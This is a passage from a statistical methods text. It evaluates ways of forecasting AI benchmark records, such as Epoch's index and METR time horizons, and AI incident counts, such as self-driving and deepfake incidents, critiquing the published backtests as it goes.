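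Neither study compares ARIMA on LOWESS- or spline-smoothed values with ARIMA on raw values, and Chen and Feng's test of trend plus residuals also left out raw ARIMA. The practice series gives 6.4 against 6.2 for the spline, but it is one invented series with six forecasts.

### When smoothing the series itself can pay

A smoother can help a lot when the last value is a one-off. The trailing median failed earlier mainly because it lags behind a rising series. An easy correction is to add the median change so far to the trailing median twice, once for the lag and once for the quarter ahead. In the practice series, the median change is 4 points at every origin. The fair comparison is the latest raw score plus one median change. The table also gives the result if the jump had been a level shift, with later scores of 54, 57, 61, 64 and 68.

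| MAE, quarters 5 to 10 | One-off jump | Level shift |
|---|---|---|
| Latest score plus 4 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Trailing median plus 8 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

The smoothed version gains 1 point if the jump was a one-off and loses 2.8 points if it was a level shift. Smoothing is therefore better on average only if the chance of a one-off is above about 74 percent. This threshold depends on the series and the size of the jump, and the correction for lag was designed with the practice series in view. But the same trade-off applies to any smoother that resists outliers, as it did to Holt's method with capped errors.

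Forecasters can estimate the probability from the history of similar series. Smoothing makes sense if evaluators later withdrew or corrected most past jumps on comparable benchmarks, but the raw value is the better starting point if most jumps lasted, as they do when a better training method spreads among developers.

### Checking a claimed gain

Someone reading that smoothing improved a forecast can work through these checks.

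1. Look for the same forecasting model on raw data, tested on the same periods, along with persistence and drift. If the study added other steps, look for the gain from smoothing alone.
2. Find out which values the smoother used at each forecast origin. If the code is available, overwrite the later values and see whether the forecasts change.
3. Find out whether the researchers chose the span, penalty or noise threshold on the test periods, and how many settings they tried.
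4. Confirm that the errors are measured against recorded values. For smoothed predictors, this means the recorded values of the quantity being forecast.
5. Check how often the prediction intervals contained the recorded values, and how wide they were. If the study reports only point forecasts, do not rely on intervals from the smoothed model.
6. Remove the one or two periods where the raw and smoothed forecasts differ most, and calculate the gain again. If it disappears, the result depends on whether those particular jumps lasted.
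7. Count the independent tests, allowing for overlapping forecast periods and series that move together.
8. Ask what noise the smoother is supposed to remove and how large it is. For a benchmark score, the number of questions and the spread between repeated runs give an estimate. If the smoother removes much more than that, it is probably removing real changes as well.

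## What tests on benchmark scores show

Researchers have separately tested forecasts of how accurately fixed models answer newer questions and forecasts of record benchmark scores. The tests on fixed models include ARIMA and exponential smoothing, but the tests on record scores mostly compare trend lines and growth curves.

### Fixed models on newer questions

Thomas and colleagues gave each forecasting method a model's accuracy in past years or months and scored the method's forecast for the next year or month. Their 19 models are 13 open-weight models from four families, plus versions of the six Qwen3 models that reason before answering. All 12 datasets provide yearly series, and ten also provide monthly ones. They also ran the monthly test on LiveCodeBench, a growing set of coding problems, using public results for 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025.

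The comparison includes a historical mean, which gives all past periods equal weight, much as a single benchmark score does. Chronos-2 is the pretrained model that led the fev-bench comparison. The table gives each method's MAE in percentage points.

| Method | Yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench (monthly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
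| Damped trend | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| ARIMA chosen by AICc | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

On the yearly series, only Chronos-2 beat persistence, by 3 percent. On the monthly series, every method except the historical mean beat persistence, and simple smoothing cut the error by 21 percent. ARIMA did slightly worse than simple smoothing in all three tests.

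Sampling error probably explains much of the difference between the yearly and monthly results. CLERC, one of the datasets, has 10,000 yes-or-no questions about legal citations per year, or about 830 per month. For a model that answers 70 percent correctly, the standard error is about 0.5 points for a yearly score and 1.6 for a monthly one. Simple smoothing averages away some of the latest period's error, all of which remains in a persistence forecast. Yearly scores have much less error to remove. Some yearly histories also have only five values, which are very few for estimating a smoothing weight.

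LiveCodeBench averages 44 problems a month, so its scores are noisier still, yet persistence had the lowest error there. The historical mean missed by 15.5 points, which suggests that accuracy changed a great deal over the two years. When accuracy changes that fast, older scores are a poor guide even if the latest one is noisy. Each forecast needed 12 months of history, so the result depends on only 12 target months, and all 28 models faced the same problems in each.

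Persistence beat the historical mean on LiveCodeBench in every check that Thomas and colleagues ran. It reduced error by 45 percent in the main test and by 39 percent in the strictest one, which used only problems newer than each model's training data. These checks compare persistence only with the historical mean, so they don't test the narrow gaps between persistence and the other methods.

The 19 models in the main test also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because a month of unusually hard questions lowers every model's score at once. Thomas and colleagues split each forecast error into the average across all 19 models and the part specific to one model. When they removed the shared part, persistence's monthly advantage over the historical mean fell from 19.8 to 3.3 percent, and Chronos-2's fell from 38.2 to 23.3 percent. Persistence's forecasts were closer on average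 than the historical mean's, but persistence was worse at choosing the best model for the next month.

In yearly data, picking a model by its past scores can lead to the wrong choice. On a task of sorting research papers by subject, Llama-3.1-70B had the best historical mean score going into each of the 11 target years, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B was best in 10 of them.

Most of the "future" questions in the main test are older than the models that answered them. The news questions end in 2020, for example, and the models may have been trained on some of the articles behind them. The test measures how well a method predicts later parts of a dated series from earlier ones. It is a less direct test of forecasting a model's accuracy on questions that nobody has written yet.

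These results don't measure progress by newer models. The study also doesn't test smoothing a series before fitting ARIMA. It uses smoothing only to make forecasts, with the simple and damped-trend exponential smoothing methods in the table.

### Forecasting Epoch's index from August 2025

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a real series of record scores to forecast. OpenAI's GPT-5 set a record of 150.0 on August 7, 2025. Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on September 3, 2026, lists a score of 167. The forecast horizon between those two dates is 392 days.

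Persistence forecasts 150. A trend forecast requires a starting date. GPT-4 had an index of 125.8 on March 14, 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The record rose by 24.2 points over the next 877 days, or 10.1 points a year. Another 392 days at that rate adds 10.8 points, for a forecast of 160.8. Starting from other records gives quite different forecasts.

| Start of the trend | Index at the start | Points per year | Forecast | Error |
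|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (persistence) | – | 0 | 150.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 10.1 | 160.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 127.3 | 17.1 | 168.4 | −1.4 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.4 | 15.1 | 166.2 | 0.8 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.3 | 12.1 | 163.0 | 4.0 |

All the trends beat persistence easily, and the two that start in April and September 2024 come within 1.5 points. But the choice of April 2024 relies partly on hindsight, because Epoch AI used data through December 2025 to date an acceleration to that month. A forecaster in August 2025 could see that records had recently risen faster, but not whether the faster pace would last.

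Before the acceleration, the record rose by only 1.5 points in the 392 days from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 17 in the 392 days after GPT-5. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. In April 2024, extending the trend since March 2023 would have given a forecast of 129 for August 2025, which is 21 points too low. The trend forecasts from August 2025 did well because the pace did not change that much afterward.

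The starting values are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7. The trend would give a forecast of about 158 if the true value were at the top of that range, and about 166 if it were at the bottom. The index has less information about old models, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* urges caution with all its estimates from before 2023.

Nobody could have made these exact calculations in August 2025. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, so the numbers in the table did not exist before GPT-5's results. Epoch AI also estimates all the models' values together, so new results change the old values. In its table with data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro has 153.99 and GPT-5.2, released a month later, has 152.03. In a mid-2026 table the values are 153.43 and 153.75, so GPT-5.2 set a record only in the later table.

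The mid-2026 table also lists Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, but the September 2026 edition lists Fable 5 at 162.5, a record. A backtest on the September edition includes a June 2026 rise that a forecaster using the earlier table would not have seen. Revisions of a point or so matter little over 13 months, but they can determine whether a one-quarter persistence forecast looks perfect.

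### How the starting date changes a trend

The starting date matters even more for METR's time horizons, which grow exponentially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports doubling times for three starting dates. The last column of the table below projects Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon one year past the model's release in November 2025.

| Start of the fit | Doubling time, new tasks | Doubling time, old tasks | One year after Opus 4.5 |
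|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 195.8 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 165.3 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 108.9 days | 93 hours |

The three forecasts differ by a factor of almost five, although they use the same measurements and the same kind of curve. Statistical error is also large. METR's 95 percent interval for the 2023 fit runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to forecasts of 57 and 26 hours. The fit from 2024 must use fewer than 11 record-setting models, because only 11 were measured on the new tasks and some of those predate 2024.

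Extended to early April 2026, the three fits give horizons of about 9, 11 and 15 hours. Globaia, a website that charts such data, puts METR's highest horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026. This favors the fit with the shortest window, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

The shortest window was much harder to justify a year earlier. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11 percent of the rate since 2019. It wrote in a later version that the trend may have accelerated in 2024. Estimates from long windows also change slowly as new data arrive. Using METR's results up to April 2026, Poleg gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series, only slightly less than the 196.5 days in METR's January table.

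Analysts who looked for a break in METR's trend disagree on its date. A post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, places the start of the faster growth in February or March 2024, while Epoch AI places it in October 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so they cannot have caused a break in February or March. Epoch AI cautions in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that its method assumes a single break, while a real acceleration may be more gradual.

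Researchers can use a backtest to choose among trends without settling what causes them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date, on four sets of record scores: Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a test of machine learning tasks. The researchers fitted each curve to the models up to a cutoff, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one model and repeated the process.

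Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best across the first three data sets. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves performed nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. On WeirdML a single straight line was best, but that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

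The backtest fits its curves only to scores from before each cutoff, but the choice to give reasoning models a separate line relies on later knowledge. The earliest cutoffs are June 2024 for the index and January 2024 for METR's horizons, when no reasoning models existed, so a forecaster at those dates would have had no reason to plan a separate line for them. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the trend changed than that anyone could have forecast the change.

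Epoch AI repeated the analysis on four versions of the data and reached the same broad conclusions on each. One version interpolates between records, so it can leak later scores into earlier points. The eight candidates did not include an ARIMA model, exponential smoothing or a curve fitted to smoothed data.

### Growth curves with a ceiling

A straight line suits Epoch's index, which has no maximum. For a benchmark scored in percent, forecasters often use a logistic curve instead:

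score = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the growth rate and *t*₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. The curve rises almost exponentially at first, is steepest at *t*₀ and then levels off. If *L* is 100 percent, the curve is a straight line in logits, the scale on which the practice series gave a forecast of 91.4 for quarter 24.

Early scores contain almost no information about the ceiling. Long before *t*₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula is approximately

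score ≈ *L* e^(−*kt*₀) × e^(*kt*)

The ceiling and the midpoint appear only in the product *L* e^(−*kt*₀), so a high ceiling with a late midpoint can give the same early scores as a low ceiling with an earlier one. The table compares two curves that both start at 1 percent and share a growth rate of ln 2, or 0.69, a quarter. One has a ceiling of 50 percent and the other 100 percent.

| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
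|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 12.3 | 28.3 | 42.0 | 47.7 |
| Ceiling 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 72.1 | 91.2 |

The curves are within half a point of each other through quarter 3 but more than 43 points apart by quarter 10. A score of 7 percent on a 50-question test has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so no fitting method could tell the curves apart in quarter 3.

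Scores in the middle of the range can be of little help in estimating a benchmark's ceiling. Suppose the questions in the practice series are so flawed that the highest possible score is 60 percent. Logistic curves with ceilings of 60 and 100 percent, each drawn through the first and last scores, both stay within 3 points of every score except the outlier in quarter 5. Their forecasts are 53.8 and 56.0 percent for quarter 11, but 57.2 and 67.5 percent for quarter 14.

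The ceiling therefore has to come from outside the series. For most benchmarks 100 percent is the natural assumption, but faulty questions can lower the real maximum, as on the original FrontierMath Tier 4. The assumption matters little when forecasting one quarter ahead, but for longer forecasts it is best to show results for two or three plausible ceilings.

### A backtest of growth curves

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* sets the ceiling at 100 percent for every benchmark except RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where a score of 1 matches a human expert. For RE-Bench, the ceiling is 1.67, the average of the highest scores that the benchmark's creators thought possible on each task.

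The paper compares six forecasting methods. Two fit a logistic curve directly to the score, as a function of either release date or the computing power used in training. The other four first forecast a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert it into a score with a logistic curve. That measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, or PC-1, the single combination of benchmark scores that best accounts for the differences between models.

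Fitting in two stages makes better use of scarce data. The straight line is fitted only to record-setting models, but the conversion to a benchmark score is fitted to all the models, which assumes that record-setters and other models follow the same relationship. Ratings are also available for most public models, while companies no longer disclose the computing power behind many of theirs.

The backtest covers 38 models on six benchmarks. The researchers divided the models by release date into four groups of similar size, fitted each method to the earliest group and forecast the next, then repeated this with the first two groups and the first three. They scored the forecasts only on record-setting models. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points.

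| Route to the benchmark score | From computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date alone, converted through a measure of general ability, gave the best forecasts, which is useful because release dates are always public. But the differences between routes may be partly noise, because each group contains only about ten models, few of them set records, and some test windows are as short as two months.

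The comparison also omits persistence and drift forecasts. A record often doesn't change over two months, so persistence might well have had an error below 8 points. Without that baseline, the table ranks the six routes but doesn't show whether any of them is worth using.

For its real forecasts, published in February 2025, the paper used the release date and the Elo rating, because PC-1 requires scores on many benchmarks. It made separate forecasts for the researchers' own simple setup and for the best public setups. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the tasks with the simple setup and 62 percent with the best public one.

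| Benchmark | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best setup | Date of reaching the target | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | Oct. 2025 – Sept. 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 – April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | December 2026 | Aug. 2025 – May 2033 |

The target is 90 percent with the best setup for the first two benchmarks and a score of 1 for RE-Bench. The intervals come from refitting the method to 10,000 random resamples of the data. They reflect the small number of models, but not the possibility that the assumed ceiling is wrong or that the pace of progress changes. Even so, the interval for RE-Bench is nearly eight years wide.

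No published comparison of these January 2026 forecasts with the later scores has turned up. A fair comparison would have to run newer models in the same setups, including the simple one. The researchers expected their forecasts to be too low because they had fitted them mostly to models that predate reasoning models. Records on Epoch's index have risen more than twice as fast for reasoning models as for others, which gives their expectation some support. But the index uses different tests, so it cannot show how far off the forecasts were.

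### Has anyone smoothed benchmark scores first?

Brief searches found no study that fits LOWESS or a spline to benchmark scores before applying ARIMA, though an unpublished or obscure one may exist. The closest studies are Thomas and colleagues' test of ARIMA on unsmoothed accuracy and Epoch AI's backtest of curves fitted to unsmoothed records.

Other studies compare forecasting methods more generally. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), for example, ranks pretrained models against ARIMA, exponential smoothing and simpler methods on data such as air quality measurements. Its air quality rankings depend on the measure of error. ARIMA comes fourth of 12 methods by RMSE but ninth by percentage error, and exponential smoothing comes seventh by RMSE but last by percentage error.

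The quarterly records of Epoch's index allow a small version of this comparison. They run from 136.6 in the third quarter of 2024 to 162.5 in the second quarter of 2026, and adding Astra's 167 for the third quarter of 2026 gives nine values. Forecasting one quarter ahead, with the fourth value as the first origin, gives five forecasts.

Each method uses only the values up to the forecast origin. The spline has a penalty weight of 1, as in the practice series, and the drift method is then applied to the smoothed values. Both forms of exponential smoothing use weights of 0.5, and Holt's trend starts at the first quarterly change.

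| Method | MAE (index points) | Forecast for 2026 Q3 (actual 167) |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.8 | 166.2 |
| Spline, then drift | 1.0 | 166.1 |
| Holt's trend | 1.3 | 165.5 |
| ARIMA chosen by AICc | 1.8 | 166.2 |
| Persistence | 3.9 | 162.5 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 7.2 | 158.7 |

Smoothing the series before forecasting made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the MAE by 0.2 points. The record rose unusually fast in the first quarter of the series, by 6.1 points. The spline treats part of that rise as noise and raises the first value from 136.6 to about 137.4, which lowers the average gain that the drift method projects. The difference in MAE is small compared with the uncertainty in the index, where the interval for a single model is several points wide.

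ARIMA's first two forecasts raise its average error. With three or four changes, the AICc selects persistence, and the forecasts are 2.5 and 5.1 points too low. With five or more changes, it selects drift, and the errors never exceed 0.8 points. In the practice series the AICc never selected drift, because the outlier made the trend look uncertain.

Simple smoothing does badly because the index has risen every quarter and the method includes no trend term. It did well on Thomas and colleagues' monthly data, where scores fluctuate and the newest one is noisy.

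This calculation has the same weaknesses as the other tests on records. It uses revised scores, includes only five forecasts, and starts in September 2024 because Epoch AI later found that growth changed then. The series has no outlier like the 50 in the practice series, so it doesn't test smoothing where it had the best chance to help. A fairer test would need dated copies of many benchmarks' scores, including some with jumps that later proved to be errors and some with jumps that lasted.

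## Forecasting incident counts

Unlike a record benchmark score, which never falls, the monthly count of one type of AI incident can stay at zero for half a year, jump to four and return to zero. The count is a whole number, and it can rise long after the month has ended because reports arrive late. It also depends on the harm per use, the amount of use and press attention.

### Zeros and whole numbers

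The usual ARIMA intervals assume that errors are symmetric and have the same spread at every level of the series. Small counts violate both assumptions. If incidents average 0.6 a month, a month with 3 incidents is 2.4 above the average, but no month can be more than 0.6 below it. Counts also vary more in busy periods than in quiet ones.

Zeros make the mean absolute error (MAE) misleading too. In the series of 75 self-driving incidents over 128 months, 73 months have no incidents. Forecasting zero for every month gives an MAE of 75/128, or 0.59, while forecasting the true average of 0.59 incidents gives a worse MAE of 0.67. The MAE is lowest for forecasts near the median, which is zero here, so a method that never predicts an incident would score well.

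The mean squared error favors forecasts near the average and is safer for sparse counts. Forecasters who give a probability for each possible count can instead use the log score, the logarithm of the probability they gave to the count that occurred.

### Poisson and negative binomial regression

The Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently at an average rate *μ*. The probability of exactly *k* events is

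P(*k*) = *μ*ᵏ e^(−*μ*) / *k*!

and the variance equals the mean. Poisson regression lets the average change over time:

ln *μ*ₜ = *a* + *bt* + ln *E*ₜ

Here *E*ₜ is the exposure, such as the number of miles driven, and *b* sets the growth in incidents per unit of exposure. The model gives the logarithm of the average count, so its forecasts cannot be negative. Without exposure data, forecasters leave out the last term, and *b* then sets the growth in the count itself.

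The many empty months in the self-driving series are consistent with a Poisson distribution. With an average of 0.59 incidents per month, the probability of a month without incidents is e^(−0.59), or about 0.56. At that rate, about 71 of the 128 months would be empty, and the database has 73.

Other counts vary more than the Poisson model allows, often because one event leads to others or draws attention to them. Negative binomial regression accounts for the extra variation by setting the variance to *μ* + *αμ*², where *μ* is the mean and *α* measures the excess. With an average of 10 incidents a month and an *α* of 0.5, the standard deviation is 7.7, compared with 3.2 under the Poisson model. The chance of a month with 20 or more incidents is 11 percent instead of 0.3 percent, so a forecaster using the negative binomial model has less reason to remove such a month as an outlier.

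### Totals that keep changing

The AI Incident Database's yearly totals depend on when someone looks them up. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives 233 incidents for 2024. By July 2025, the 2024 total was 265, according to The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025). For 2025, an analysis that Voice&Data covered in early 2026 gives 346 incidents, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362.

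The 2026 report compares 362 incidents with the older count of 233, which gives growth of 55 percent. Compared with 265, growth is 37 percent. The report warns that the database's editors keep updating past years. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that the database probably undercounts incidents. Taking the newest total from one report and the previous year's total from an older report will overstate growth.

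Part of the delay comes from the database. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, writes that some incidents added between August and October 2025 had surfaced late or were processed some time after the first press reports. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, describes a project on a tight budget whose staff have annotated more than 5,000 reports by hand. The recorded count could therefore fall if the project lost editors, even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

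### Nowcasting

Nowcasting means estimating the present or recent past from incomplete data. For incidents, it means estimating how many have happened but are not yet in the database. The simplest method estimates the total by dividing the recorded count by the share of incidents usually recorded within the time elapsed.

Abraham and colleagues fitted a distribution to the reporting delays for self-driving incidents. Its parameters imply a median delay of about 17 days, but the average is 170 days because a few reports arrive very late. About 59 percent of incidents are reported within 30 days and 82 percent within 180 days. If two incidents from a given month have been recorded 30 days later, the simple method estimates a total of 2 / 0.59, or about 3.4. If none have been recorded, it estimates zero, even if reports are still on their way.

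The Poisson model gives a better estimate for sparse counts. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution with average *μ*, and each has reached the database with probability *p*, then the number still missing also follows a Poisson distribution, with average *μ*(1 − *p*), regardless of how many have been recorded. With an average of 0.6 incidents a month, the expected number missing after 30 days is 0.6 × 0.41, or about 0.25. Adding this to the recorded count gives an estimate of 2.25 for the month with two recorded incidents and 0.25 for the month with none.

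The Poisson estimate assumes that the forecaster knows the average. If a real surge has begun, dividing by the reporting share adjusts to it at once, while the Poisson estimate stays too low until the forecaster updates the average. But division is very unstable when few reports have arrived. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues multiplied the latest month's count by as much as five, so one extra report could raise the estimate by five incidents.

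Their delays also run only from the incident to a press report. They leave out the time editors take to add the incident to the database, so the correction is probably too small for a forecaster working from the latest copy.

### Self-driving vehicles

Abraham and colleagues forecast self-driving incidents for the 12 months after February 2025 with an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, selected by the Akaike criterion. Its moving average coefficient was −0.954, which makes it equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.046 on the newest observation. An observation's weight therefore halves about every 15 months. February 2025 had an estimated four incidents, the most in any month, but it raised the forecast by only about 0.15 incidents per month.

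The forecast is 0.8 incidents for every month, with a 95 percent interval from −0.9 to 2.5. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a negative count is impossible, and they recommend count models for estimating probabilities. But the interval is still reasonable at this level, because it contains the counts 0, 1 and 2, which have a combined probability of 95 percent under a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.8. The normal approximation would be less accurate if incidents became common, because the interval would keep its width while the real variation grew.

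The more important difference is in the trend. The negative binomial regression on the same series estimates growth of about 12 percent a year. Its coefficients imply an average of 1.1 incidents a month at the end of the series, rising to 1.2 a month twelve months later. Over those 12 months, ARIMA forecasts about 10 incidents and the regression about 14. A Poisson total of that size has a standard deviation of 3 or 4, so one year of data could not show which forecast was better.

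The trend also depends on how researchers date the incidents. It rises if they use the date an incident happened and falls if they use the date the press reported it. The variance is 1.2 times the average by incident date, but Abraham and colleagues also give a factor of more than 12, which apparently comes from the counts by report date. One fatal crash can produce dozens of articles, so a forecast based on articles will mostly track press coverage.

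### The comparison with California's records

Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report every collision within ten days and disclose how many miles their vehicles drive, which allows a rare check on incident counts based on press reports. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly collision reports with the incident database. They give the period as January 2019 to February 2025 and count 85 months, but those dates span only 74.

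The correlation between the two series was 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months raised it to at most 0.20, which was still not significant. Each month in each series was also assigned to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two series were in the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance.

Some of the mismatch arises because the database records so few incidents. If California averaged nine collisions a month with a standard deviation of five, and the press reported one in 15 at random, the correlation between monthly collisions and press reports would be only about 0.4, even though every report described a real collision. The observed correlation of 0.12 is well below that. The two sources also cover different events, since the incident database includes incidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance system and crashes outside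 California.

Forecasts based on press counts can be badly wrong. Cruise, which ran robotaxis in San Francisco, suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the incident database was busier in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because press coverage surged. A forecaster who relied on the database would have concluded that risk was rising when most of Cruise's cars were off the road.

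The mileage data also show why incident counts should be divided by a measure of use. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell over the period, which Abraham and colleagues take as a sign that growing use, not growing risk, drives the counts. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, because the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27) and the incidents come from several states while the miles come only from California.

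### Deepfakes

Deepfake incidents are more frequent and have a clear level shift. The database has 296 from March 2017 to September 2025, an average of 2.9 a month. The monthly average was 0.7 or less until the end of 2022. It was 6.7 from January 2023 to January 2025 and 13.2 from February to September 2025.

Abraham and colleagues forecast the next 12 months with three models, including Prophet and a Gaussian process. Prophet is forecasting software that extends a trend whose slope can change at certain dates. A Gaussian process fits a flexible curve that returns toward an average beyond the data.

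| Model | Incidents per month | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0–6 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) | 8.8 | 5–12 |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12–21 |

The Gaussian process and Prophet intervals do not overlap, so at least one must be badly wrong. The Gaussian process forecast is close to the average for the whole series, as if the level shift had never happened. The ARIMA forecast is a third below the level of the latest eight months. Abraham and colleagues treat the spread as a sign of deep uncertainty and advise planning for several scenarios. They also offer the average of the three, 9.3, as a central estimate, but they did not backtest any of the models, so there is no evidence that the average is more accurate than the individual forecasts.

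The ARIMA interval is also too narrow. Even if the average were exactly 8.8 and incidents were independent, only about 83 percent of months would have between 5 and 12 incidents. The interval is too narrow partly because ARIMA uses one error variance for the whole series, including years with almost no incidents. A negative binomial model avoids this problem because its variance grows with the average.

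In the analysis that Voice&Data covered, Cybernews linked 179 of the incidents recorded for 2025 to deepfakes, or about 15 a month. Prophet's forecast is the closest to this rate, but the comparison does not test the forecast, because most of 2025 came before the forecast origin and Cybernews used its own categories.

The deepfake data also show how much the choice of exposure measure matters. No one counts deepfakes made, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on GitHub, giving less weight to older interest. With that adjustment and another for search interest, the eight months with 13.2 incidents each had roughly average risk. By the raw count, deepfake incidents have never been so common, but the adjusted figure suggests that they are no more common than the spread of the tools would predict. Which to forecast depends on whether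 the user needs to plan staff for handling cases or to judge whether the technology is becoming more dangerous.

### A forecast of yearly totals

A team at a 2025 hackathon forecast the AI Incident Database's yearly totals to 2030. It used Poisson regression with a change in trend at 2021, flexible spline terms and extra weight on recent years. In the backtest, the team forecast 2022, 2023 and 2024 using only data from the years before each. The baseline multiplied the average of the last three years by the recent growth rate.

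| Year | Recorded | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 11 | 55 |
| MAE | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model's MAE is 41 percent lower than the baseline's, but the entire advantage comes from 2024, and the baseline was closer in the other two years. The baseline is also weak for a growing series, because a three-year average is centered a year before the latest value, and one year's growth is not enough to make up the gap. Repeating the last year's growth rate would have given 149 × 149/98, or 227, for 2024, an error of 12, which is almost the same as the model's.

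The 2021 change in trend is another concern because the team added it after seeing that counts rose faster from about 2021. A forecaster at the end of 2021 would have had little basis for it. The backtest therefore uses a model designed with knowledge of later years, even though its training data exclude them.

The team also tuned the width of its 90 percent intervals on the same three test years until all three totals fell inside, so this coverage doesn't show how well the intervals would do on new years. Even without tuning, three hits would be weak evidence, since intervals with a true coverage of 80 percent would contain all three totals about half the time.

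The project's figures for 2025 are inconsistent. Its table forecasts 302 incidents, but the text gives 215 "after assimilation", meaning after scaling up the part of the year already recorded. The recorded total for 2024 is also 215. The headline claim that incidents will grow 6 to 11 times by 2030 comes from dividing a range of 1,250 to 2,500 by 215. Dividing by 302 gives growth of 4 to 8 times. In the table, misuse by malicious actors also falls from 83 incidents in 2024 to 76 in 2025, although the method is supposed to prevent any category from falling.

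The forecast of 302 is 60, or 17 percent, below the 362 incidents now recorded for 2025. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the project counted 215 incidents for 2024, while other counts give 233 and 265. The team merged the database with MIT's risk labels, which may have dropped incidents without a label. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model assigns labels of this kind from the database's reports, and they can differ from expert judgment. If the project's method captured the same share of incidents in 2025 as in 2024, the comparable total would be between 294 and 334, and the forecast would be somewhere between 3 percent too high and 10 percent too low.

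Simple methods applied to the project's totals for 2022 to 2024 give the following forecasts for 2025.

| Method | Forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Persistence | 215 |
| Drift | 274 |
| Hackathon model | 302 |
| Constant percentage growth | 318 |

Growth matters far more than the details of the model. The last two forecasts differ by only 16 incidents, and which is more accurate depends on how one counts incidents in 2025. The constant-growth forecast uses a rate of 48 percent a year, close to the 50 percent that Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, gives for 2022 to 2024.

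The model forecasts 438 incidents in 2026 and 1,902 in 2030, continuing this growth at about 44 percent a year. Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1253 by the end of October 2025, and its home page listed incident 1697 in September 2026, a pace of about 500 new entries a year. Some of those entries describe older incidents, so the 2026 forecast is at least plausible. The backtest only looked one year ahead, so it does not support the 2030 forecast. The team notes that growth would probably level off once AI is in use everywhere.

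### Exponential smoothing on the OECD's data

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds incidents automatically in news stories in many languages, so its counts are much higher than those of the AI Incident Database. Its monthly count averaged about 20 in 2018, exceeded 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) used exponential smoothing to project this series from October 2024 to 2030.

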